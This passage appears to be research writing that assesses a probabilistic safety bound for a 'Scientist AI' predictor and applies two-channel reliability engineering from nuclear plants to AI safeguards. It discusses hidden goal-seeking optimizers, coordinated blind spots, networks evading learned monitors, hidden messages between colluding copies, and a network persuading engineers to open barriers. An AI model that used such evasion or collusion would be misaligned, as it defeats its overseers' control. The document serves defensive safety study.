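| High | 1 | 2 | 10% |
| Medium | 4 | 12 | 30% |
| Low | 2 | 10 | 60% |

R_shell is 4 in a million, from the medium band, and C_bad is 5, from the low band, so the bound is 20 in a million (4 × 5). The actual chance of a dangerous network is 9.8 in a million (0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.6 × 10).

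The theorem can hold even when its bound is too weak to be useful. If training turned a band in which one network in a million was dangerous into one in which all of them were, C_bad would be a million and the bound would be 100%. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the result, describes the chance of a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions, and adds that the case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. One of those assumptions, which the theorem does not prove, is that R_shell and C_bad are small.

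R_shell is also hard to judge. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a network with random weights is very unlikely to have a persistent goal, because a goal in a complex world takes many coordinated choices. That is convincing for typical random networks, which predict badly, but R_shell also covers the low-loss bands, which contain the extremely rare random networks that predict as well as trained ones. These networks would have to model the world well, including how people respond to forecasts. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they need the stronger claim that dangerous networks are rare at every level of loss.

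### Training that ignores consequences

The main argument for a small C_bad is that training does not reward the network for becoming dangerous. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to forecast the World Cup accurately. The player can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. A network would have a similar opportunity if training rewarded it for forecasts that came true after people had acted on them.

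Consequence-invariant training removes the opportunity by requiring that the loss, the weight updates and the choice among saved versions of the network not depend on the actual, predicted or desired effects of releasing its answers. Keeping the version that made the fewest errors after release would break this rule, because a version that steered events towards its forecasts would look accurate. The network may still learn to predict the effects of its answers, because training can compare those predictions with the honest posterior without favouring one effect over another.

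Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition based on symmetry. Let σ be a relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. If Q_t is the Predictor after step t, training is consequence-invariant when

P(σQ_t given σQ_{t−1}) = P(Q_t given Q_{t−1})

for every such σ. In other words, training treats a Predictor and its relabelled twin alike. The honest posterior gives the same answers before and after any of these relabellings, so a network that reached it would have no preference between futures that differ only in their labels.

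One example in the paper is a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. The published forecast sets the chance of a step to the right, as long as it lies between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range makes itself correct, so accuracy alone does not determine which forecast the Predictor gives. A Predictor could drive the marker to +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker was to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it was to the right. Requiring the Predictor to be invariant under swapping left and right rules this out. An invariant Predictor that favours a step to the right at −5 must favour a step to the left equally strongly at +5, but the policy that aims for +10 favours the right at both points.

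However, a policy that drives the marker to 0 passes the test, because it is its own mirror image. The symmetry therefore protects only against goals that some relabelling would turn into a different goal. Bengio and colleagues note this limit and say the formal requirement is hard to check from a network's behaviour. They also apply the requirement to the training process, not to the half-trained network, which will almost certainly make lopsided errors. Such a network could still become dangerous by accident, so C_bad need not equal 1.

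### Ten thousand errors at 1% each

To show how small R_shell might be, Bengio and colleagues put numbers on their example of a chatbot that slowly damages its users' mental health. A Predictor acts as the chatbot's guardrail, and it would have to misjudge a long series of replies as safe. With 100 users and 100 critical replies each, that makes 10,000 errors. If 1% of the networks in a band make any particular one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is

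0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues call this an "unstructured independence heuristic" and describe the 1% as illustrative. They also state that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the actual fraction of networks that make all the errors, however those errors are related, so the theorem holds even if the errors are dependent. But dependence undermines the reason for expecting R_shell to be so small.

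An earlier version of the calculation used the game of Go. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, estimated that about one move in 100 is good enough to beat a reasonable opponent and that a game takes about 100 moves. A player who chose moves at random would then win with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. Bengio concluded that predictors that bias their answers to gain power make up an exponentially small part of the space of all predictors.

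Multiplying the probabilities can mislead, as Go shows. A network that wins one game against a reasonable opponent will probably win most of the others, because the same skill chooses its moves in every game. Multiplying 10^−200 across ten games would put the probability of winning them all at 10^−2,000. The figure of 10^−200 is correct for a player who picks every move at random, but such players are a negligible share of those who win. Failures in separately written programs were also dependent, though less strongly, with programs failing on the same inputs.

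### A single feature behind all the errors

A network might learn to treat calm, supportive language as harmless. If a manipulative chatbot used such language in every reply, this one feature might lower the guardrail's estimate of harm in all 10,000 cases, even if the network had no goal. A network with a hidden goal could produce the same effect through a feature that lowered the estimate whenever a question concerned H.

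If F is the event that a network has the feature, then

P(all errors) ≥ P(F) × P(all errors given F).

Suppose specifying the feature takes 100 bits and each bit halves the chance that a random network has it (these figures are illustrative, not from Bengio and colleagues). P(F) is then 2^−100, or about 10^−30. If the feature produces all 10,000 errors half the time, their joint probability is at least 4 × 10^−31, which is about 10^19,970 times as large as the heuristic estimate.

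The gap is easier to understand in bits. An event with a probability of 1% corresponds to 6.6 bits, so 10,000 independent errors, each with that probability, correspond to about 66,400 bits. The heuristic in effect specifies every error separately, while the feature is a short rule that generates them all. The table shows how far training could enrich the dangerous fraction before the bound reached 1%, if R_shell equalled the probability in the middle column.

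| Bits needed to specify the cause of the errors | Probability in a random network | C_bad at which the bound reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 10^−6 | 10^4 |
| 50 | About 10^−15 | 10^13 |
| 100 | About 10^−30 | 10^28 |
| 66,400 (every error separately) | About 10^−20,000 | 10^19,998 |

A compact feature therefore sets a lower bound on R_shell. A bound of 10^−30 would do no harm by itself, but it could be much higher for two reasons. First, many different features might produce the same errors, and a million of them at 10^−30 each could bring the total to about 10^−24. Second, a network in a low-loss band must already recognise dangerous situations and predict how people react to them, so a feature that reused these abilities and only reduced the final estimate might take far fewer than 100 extra bits.

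Halving the probability for each extra bit is an assumption. Scientist AI's designers build this rule into the prior over theories, where ten extra bits reduce the probability by a factor of 1,024, but random weights don't follow it. The true probability of a compact feature could be higher or lower than the rule implies.

The effect on C_bad is probably more serious. If the errors had 10,000 separate causes, training would have to favour 10,000 unrelated coincidences before dangerous networks became common, but with a single cause it has to favour only one. Training makes particular features vastly more common than they are in random networks. Most of that increase doesn't count towards C_bad, because C_bad compares networks of equal loss, and equally accurate random networks would have many of the same useful features. But if training tends to find a crude shortcut early and keep it, the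 shortcut could be much more common in trained networks than in random networks that predict equally well. If a feature had a frequency of 10^−30 in those random networks and appeared in one trained network in a thousand, C_bad would be 10^27.

### Replies to the single-feature objection

Bengio and colleagues apply their argument to any source of coordinated errors, whether an ordinary approximation error or an inner optimizer, which is a part of the network that has learned to pursue its own goal. The argument therefore does not rely on the errors having separate causes.

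Coordinated errors raise the loss because each one departs from the honest posterior. The design also requires questions about harm to make up at least a fixed share of training, so a fault that affected many of them would raise the loss substantially, and training would tend to remove it. A narrow fault raises the loss much less. Suppose the loss uses logarithmic scoring, a standard way to score probabilities, and the Predictor gives a 0.1% chance of harm where the honest posterior gives 1%. The added loss is about 0.014 per question. If one training question in 10,000 is of this kind, the average loss rises by about 0.0000014, which other errors could easily mask.

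A higher loss also does not lower R_shell, because it only moves the network to another band and R_shell is the maximum over all bands. With enough computation, however, the Predictor should approach the honest posterior and become as safe as the posterior itself. This separate result needs neither R_shell nor C_bad, and Bengio and colleagues offer it to readers who doubt that C_bad is small. It describes the limit of training, so it cannot show that a network is safe after any particular amount of training.

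They also argue that explanations would expose a hidden agent. If the network explained its data by assuming a malicious agent, that assumption should appear among the Explainer's statements. An honest estimate of harm should then rise, since malicious agents cause harm, and the guardrail would withhold more answers. An explanation that sounded plausible but did not support its conclusion would violate the consistency that training enforces between probabilities.

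This reply works best for a feature that can be put into words. For example, the assumption that supportive language is harmless might never be stated, yet it could shift the probability at every step of a chain in the same direction. The steps would be consistent because the same feature had distorted them all. Training might catch the distortion if some steps had known answers, but not by checking consistency alone.

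Consequence-invariant training protects best against features that serve a goal. The loss does not reward the network for bringing about H, so such a feature would have to arise by accident and survive without lowering the loss. An innocent shortcut, however, can lower the loss. If supportive language is harmless in nearly all the training data, a network with limited computation could learn to treat all such language as harmless, even with no reward for consequences. The argument that training does not produce schemers is therefore stronger than the argument that it does not produce correlated blind spots, although the theorem has to cover both.

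### The terms in Appendix B

In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues divide the risk in one loss band B into four terms:

P(dangerous, in band B, after t steps) ≤ exp(K_B(t) + K_B^μ + log N_H − d_B Ψ_B).

The last term makes danger rare, and the other three work against it. A single feature behind all the errors could affect every one.

| Term | What it measures | Effect of a single feature |
|---|---|---|
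| d_B Ψ_B | How rare dangerous patterns of error are in an idealised, evenly spread set of Predictors | Could shrink if the feature barely affects the loss |
| K_B^μ | How much more common these patterns are in real random networks than in the idealised set | Could grow, because shared weights move many answers together |
| log N_H | How many different patterns would lead to the harm | Grows if many features would do |
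| K_B(t) | How strongly the information that training uses can single out dangerous networks | Could grow if the feature has a recognisable effect on training |

The rarity comes from the large number of questions a Predictor can answer. Let d_B be roughly that number, and let m_H be the number of independent errors that the harm requires. If a Predictor's errors were equally likely to point in any direction, the share of its total squared error that fell on harm-relevant answers would average m_H / d_B. With a million questions and 10,000 relevant errors, the average share is 1%. Under the appendix's formula for larger shares, the chance that the share reaches even 2% is at most about 10^−850.

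Errors in a real network are more likely in some directions than others, because every answer depends on the same weights. Bengio and colleagues warn that harmful errors can stop being rare if they lie along flat directions, which are changes to the Predictor that hardly affect its loss. Their definition of m_H also counts only independent errors. If one feature produced all 10,000 errors, m_H might be close to one, and the comparison with 10,000 separate errors would no longer apply.

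Training responds to features such as gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would alter the loss), the remaining errors and the state of the training algorithm. The feature-information term, K_B(t), is the natural logarithm of the largest factor by which knowing these features raises the probability that a network is dangerous. If one network in 10^30 is dangerous overall, but one in 10^20 is dangerous among those with a certain pattern of gradients, K_B(t) is at least ln(10^10), or about 23.

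Bengio and colleagues expect K_B(t) to grow no faster than m_H. For 10,000 separate errors at 1% each, the exponent is about −46,000, so K_B(t) could be large without coming close to cancelling it. For a 100-bit feature, the exponent is only −69, and a K_B(t) of 60 would nearly cancel it. K_B(t) should also be smaller in that case, because m_H is smaller. Whether it would be small enough is an open question, since the expected growth rate is a conjecture and does not determine the constant.

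### A partial answer on eliciting latent knowledge

A network with a harmful feature might represent the danger correctly but report it wrongly. Getting a model to report what it internally represents is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Scientist AI's designers address this problem by having the network use ordinary language for facts it cannot observe directly. Because the training data separate facts from claims, people can ask whether something is true instead of what a person would say about it.

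Bengio does not claim a complete solution, because the system might fail to reveal information it has learned. With enough data and computation, however, its high-confidence claims should be reliable, and the guardrail can refuse when the system is uncertain. Future harm is rarely certain, so the designers ask a question that has a definite answer, such as whether the posterior probability of harm lies between 0.90 and 0.95.

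The promise depends on words keeping their ordinary meaning inside the network. When asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio said the meanings might drift, and suggested tests that compare them with an ordinary language model's. A drift in the meaning of "harm" would be a single cause affecting every estimate of harm, since they all use the word. Bengio and colleagues reply that only a drift coordinated towards H would be dangerous, and that such a drift should be rare. But a change in the meaning of one word could produce that coordination by itself.

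Beliefs that the network never puts into words remain a gap. The paper argues that the safety case doesn't require closing this gap completely, because a hidden optimizer must either reveal itself in the explanations or produce coordinated errors, which the theorem covers. If a feature never appears in the explanations, they provide no second, independent safeguard, so all the protection comes from C_bad × R_shell.

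### Testing the bound

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to disprove a claimed value of R_shell. Researchers would create many networks with random weights and train many others independently, to learn which loss bands each process reaches. Red teams would then search for dangerous Predictors within narrow bands, especially those where training tends to end. If they found many in one band, R_shell could not be small.

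The test can refute a small R_shell but cannot confirm one. If 1,000 networks sampled fairly from a band included no dangerous ones, researchers could be 95% confident only that the dangerous fraction of the band was below about 0.3%. Confirming a fraction of 10^−30 this way would take about 3 × 10^30 networks. Sampling fairly is also hard, because random weights almost never give a low loss. Bengio and colleagues suggest using physicists' methods for sampling rare energy levels, or adding controlled noise to training. A targeted search avoids that difficulty, but it can only show that dangerous networks exist and cannot measure how common they are. The red team would also need a substitute for the honest posterior, which nobody can compute exactly.

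The appendix suggests a separate check on K_B(t). Researchers could test whether, among networks with similar losses, gradients and other information available to training predict some measurable proxy for danger. If they predict it strongly, that would be a warning that C_bad may be large.

Independence would be easier to test. Researchers could give many trained networks the same safety questions with known answers, and count how often a single network gets several wrong. If errors occurred together far more often than their separate rates would predict, as Knight and Leveson found for programs, the heuristic would be wrong by a measurable amount. Researchers could then look for a feature the errors share, disable it, and see whether the errors disappeared together.

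### Criticism of an earlier bound

The closest published criticism concerns an earlier bound, which Bengio and other colleagues presented in 2025. It limits the probability of harm by using the most cautious of the theories that remain plausible given the data, and it holds only if the true theory is among those the system considers. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post, argues that checking this condition for a system in the open world would amount to checking that its model of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was meant to solve. The post presents this as remaining work rather than a refutation.

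The proof of the 2026 theorem does not need the true theory, because it defines danger in terms of the honest posterior, but a similar objection applies to C_bad. To measure C_bad, researchers would have to know what fraction of trained networks in each band is dangerous, and anyone who knew that could calculate the overall risk without the theorem. The theorem is therefore useful only if someone can show in another way that C_bad is small, for example from the symmetry of the training process. Bengio and colleagues have not yet derived a numerical limit on C_bad from that symmetry, and they list the effect of added training noise on C_bad as a subject for further theory and experiments.

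## Pairing a complex safety channel with a simple one

Nobody can yet calculate either factor in the bound that Bengio and colleagues proved for Scientist AI. British nuclear regulators had a similar problem around 1990, when the designers of a new power station, Sizewell B, wanted a computer program to shut down the reactor in an emergency, but no one could show that the program was free of mistakes. The station also has a much simpler shutdown system of a different kind. Pairing the program with this simpler system allows a calculation that pairing two complex systems would not.

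### The two systems at Sizewell B

The reactor's primary protection system runs on software, and its secondary system uses hardwired circuits that need no program. Either can shut the reactor down alone. A minister told the UK Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary one against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989).

The primary system is complex because it does a great deal. Wilson's talk slides, *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station*, show four parallel guardlines that vote, with inputs ranging from neutron flux to control rod positions. Voting helps if a part breaks in one guardline, but not if all four share a mistake. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) puts the program at about 100,000 lines, too many for anyone to claim plausibly that it was completely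 correct. The target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down.

Hansard's *Sizewell B* records that the inspectors asked for evidence of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and testing from prototype to production. Such evidence can support a claim of a low failure rate, but not a claim that the program will never fail. *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) reports that the reliability claimed for both systems depended on the common-mode failure rates assessors assigned to them, not on random breakdowns. More reliable parts would therefore not have raised the claimed reliability.

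Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still asks for this kind of pairing. Its *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) advises inspectors that the best justifiable claim for a single computer-based safety system is one failure in 10,000 demands. Where the most important safety functions need two different systems and one uses a computer, the other should not. Under the same guidance, if several low-integrity computer systems help to prevent the same accident, the operator should claim no more than about a tenfold reduction in risk for all of them together. The multiplication rule would give a thousandfold reduction for three such systems.

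### Multiplying by the chance of imperfection

Multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities would assume that they fail independently, which experiments with separately written programs give good reason to doubt. An unusual accident could be hard for both. Littlewood and Rushby found that it is valid to instead multiply the probability that the complex channel fails by the probability that the simple channel is imperfect.

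Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it would never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it ran. They leave out random hardware breakdowns, which engineers understand better and can add separately. A program of 100,000 lines has no realistic chance of being perfect, but a small circuit might be. Since nobody can be certain that it is, they call such a channel "possibly perfect".

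Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and a perfect channel never fails, so

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × p_B

= p_A × p_B.

The first line is pessimistic because it assumes that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. The last line is valid because the circuit's imperfection is the same on every demand. Learning that the circuit has a flaw somewhere doesn't help an engineer judge whether today's demand is hard, so the chance that the program fails today stays the same. But if the engineer learns that the circuit failed today, the demand is probably hard, and the program is more likely to have failed too.

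Suppose the program fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the circuit has a flaw. In the worst case, the flaw affects exactly the demands on which the program fails. The circuit's failure probability is then 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. Because the circuit fails only when the program does, this is also the probability that both fail, and it equals p_A × p_B. Multiplying the two failure probabilities would wrongly give one in 100 million.

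This is the risk per demand, but the risk over a lifetime is higher. If the circuit is flawed, the system fails on one demand in 1,000 for as long as it is in service, so it will almost certainly fail at least once in 10,000 demands. The chance of at least one failure over those demands is therefore close to 1%, the chance that the circuit is flawed. A reactor seldom needs an emergency shutdown, but an AI system may answer millions of queries, so p_B matters more for AI than the product does.

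### When doubts about the channels are linked

The product is valid if the assessor knows p_A and p_B, but in practice both are judgements that the same worry may affect. For example, if the program fails in a test, assessors may suspect that its developers misunderstood what the reactor needs. If the circuit's designers worked from the same understanding, the assessors should doubt the circuit too.

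Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that everyone understood the requirements. If they did, the program fails on one demand in 10,000 and the circuit has a 0.1% chance of a flaw. If they did not, the figures are one in 100 and 10%. The averages are 0.109% for the program and 1.09% for the circuit, and multiplying them gives about 0.0012%. The correct calculation multiplies within each case before averaging:

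0.9 × 0.0001 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0001,

or 0.01%, more than eight times as high.

Littlewood and Rushby propose putting all such shared worries into a separate term, C, the probability of a fault common to both channels. They assume that the system certainly fails if there is such a fault, which gives

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates when there is no common fault. In their example, C is one in 100,000, P_A is one in 1,000 and P_B is one in 100, for a total of about two in 100,000. If both P_A and P_B fell to one in 10,000, the total would still be about one in 100,000, because C would not have changed. British nuclear guidance recommends going no lower than one in 100,000 for common-cause faults, however good the evidence seems.

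A rule by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo works without assuming that the doubts are unrelated. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that p_B is too, can be at least 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. In the worst case, the 5% and 10% doubts never overlap, so they total 15%. The rule does not show how likely failure could be in that remaining 15%, so it gives a confidence level, not an overall probability of failure.

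### Three limits that could serve as the simple channel

In an AI system, the complex channel could be a learned monitor that searches answers for hidden messages, and the simple channel could be a barrier that keeps old answers from returning as inputs. If the monitor misses 10% of attempts and the barrier has a 1% chance of having a gap, the risk that a hidden calculation continues across queries is at most 0.1% per attempt. A more capable network might evade the monitor every time, which would raise the risk to at most 1%.

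This ceiling holds because a network's ability affects whether it finds a gap, but not whether a gap exists. Littlewood and Rushby's pessimistic assumption that every gap is fatal already allows for the most capable network possible. Engineers would have to count a gap as an imperfection even if only a superhuman network could exploit it. They would also have to prove that the network has no way to create a gap, for instance by helping to write the barrier's software or by persuading an engineer to open the barrier.

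| Limit | What engineers must verify | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No physical return path | Every cable, file and person that could carry an answer back into a query | Memory and hidden calculation across queries | What one answer can do, and goals already in the weights |
| Fixed number of computation steps | Layers, loops, input length, and that the network runs only once per query | The longest chain of dependent steps | How much the network has learned to do in each step |
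| Hard cap on output size | The list of permitted outputs, and that nothing else leaves the machine | Information per answer | What people do with the answer |

One-way connections have a nuclear precedent. When ONR reviewed the UK EPR reactor design, it required the safety case to show that the protection system had only outward network communications to other systems, so that a fault elsewhere couldn't reach it over the network. An AI that answers questions needs an input, so designers can't isolate it as fully. They could draw every query from material recorded before the system gave its first answer, or send the answers only to people who never write queries. Either arrangement makes the system less useful, and neither is easy to verify once many people are involved.

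The limit on computation is easier to check because all the steps happen in one machine. Ordinary software can count them, and a separate hardware counter could stop the processor at the limit even if that software had a bug. But the limit is a simple channel only against long serial calculations, not planning in general.

For the output cap, engineers could build a small gateway that accepts a number and releases one of 101 codes after a fixed delay, and they could test every code. But p_B must also include the chance that information leaves through a channel nobody counted. Littlewood and Rushby similarly distinguish perfection from a valid proof, because a proof shows that a design meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong.

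The formula applies only to harms that the limit would prevent by itself, as Sizewell's secondary system can shut down the reactor by itself. None of the three limits stops a network from giving a single misleading "yes" that it can work out in one pass, so no simple channel guards against that harm, and preventing it depends entirely on training.

### Guards with and without AI

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised 2025), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby apply the idea of a possibly perfect channel to AI. They distinguish guards that engineers can fully examine from guards that themselves depend on AI. An unmanned aircraft can have the first kind if it is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace, because a conventional navigation system can check its position and take over when it strays. A self-driving car is harder to guard because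 the guard has to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles, which usually takes AI.

As with the car's guard, nobody understands a learned monitor well enough to claim that it is perfect, so p_B would be close to one and the product would give no benefit. The monitor's failure rate can still be low, but combining it with another system's rate requires knowing the covariance between their failures. Bloomfield and Rushby say that there is no feasible way to confirm that two AI systems fail independently, and no strong reason to believe that they do.

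Separating the systems may still help. A telecoms engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) argues that AI-generated code and its guardrails should come from separate AI systems, for the same reason that developers should not test their own work. This separation reduces the coupling between the code and the guardrail, but it doesn't make the guardrail a simple channel.

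Testing can't make up for being unable to inspect a network either. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if all we know about a system is that it has run for some period without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is only about 50%. If assessors are already 95% confident from examining the design that it has no faults, the same test supports a prediction about ten times as long. Testing is therefore much more useful for a gateway that engineers can read line by line than for a network they can't, even before accounting for networks that can detect when they are being tested.

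Learned monitors have a place in this scheme. A nuclear plant has an ordinary control system, a limitation system that steps in early to keep the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system that guarantees safety. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. A learned monitor could similarly catch most problems early, so that a crude but reliable guard rarely has to act.

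In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby go further and urge developers to stop trying to align opaque models, which they call an intractable problem, and to build safe systems around them instead. This advice is too strong for general-purpose AI, because they concede that its correct behaviour is hard to specify or check, and that the checker would probably need AI too. Their advice suits the Predictor better, because engineers can list all of its permitted answers. They also consider human-level general AI remote, but the case for external limits doesn't depend on that forecast.

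### Lost usefulness and pressure to relax

Simple guards are crude. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car whose only reliable guard is an emergency brake. The brake would miss some dangers and stop the car abruptly for others, and the main system would have to drive so as to avoid setting it off. The drawbacks could be greater for AI, since a shutdown system acts only on demand while a cap on output restricts every answer. Closing the return path has a particular drawback for Scientist AI, because its guardrail may need the query history to detect harm that builds up slowly.

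Drawbacks like these create pressure to relax a limit, and an aircraft incident shows how that can happen during design. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer could not get its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer discarded its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. This rule made the independent monitor depend on the system it monitored, which removed most of its value.

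A physical limit is probably harder to relax unnoticed than a software setting, because someone has to install a cable or replace a part. Developers could also require a new safety assessment before any such change. Even with both measures, a company would still have a commercial reason to make the change, and it may decide openly that a more useful system is worth the risk.

### Specification errors

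Two channels can both work as specified and still fail if the specification is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no modern aircraft accident has come from failing to build the system to its specification. They attribute all the system failures to mistakes made earlier, in deciding what the system must do. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements had not addressed the failure of a single sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow.

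A monitor that works as specified can even make an emergency worse. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. A proof that the monitor met its specification would not have prevented this.

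Stacked limits on an AI could share a specification error, such as the belief that a dangerous message must be long. Designers who believed this might set an output cap too high to stop short signals and train a monitor to look only for long ones. Both protections would then miss a one-bit signal between copies of the network that already share a plan. This error belongs in C, and neither a better monitor nor a more careful proof would reduce it. Designers could reduce it by asking people who did not write the specification to look for harms it omits.

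### Sagan's objection to redundancy

Adding security forces at nuclear facilities was a common proposal after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that doing so could make the facilities less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* summarises Sagan's three mechanisms as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation, and reports that a simulation supported two of them.

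Common-mode error means that an added protection can itself defeat the others. If each guard has a one in 1,000 chance of secretly working for terrorists, the chance that a force includes at least one such guard is about 0.5% with five guards and 4.9% with 50. Among AI protections, those that need their own access and abilities carry the greatest risk. A learned monitor that reads all past answers may open a new return path. Removing a network connection adds no component that could compromise the system, but a gateway or counter adds a small one that engineers have to check.

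Social shirking occurs when people do less because they expect others to catch the problem. The team that maintains a learned monitor might neglect it because the output is capped anyway, while the team responsible for the cap relies on the monitor. If the monitor stops working, p_B remains a ceiling, but only for harms that the cap would prevent by itself.

Overcompensation happens when an organisation takes greater risks because it feels protected. For example, a company might deploy a more capable model because a hard limit is in place. If the limit has a 1% chance of a flaw, it divides the risk by 100, so the complex channel's failure rate would have to rise a hundredfold to cancel the benefit. A second learned monitor that catches half of what the first one misses only halves the risk, so the first monitor's failure rate would only have to double to cancel the benefit.
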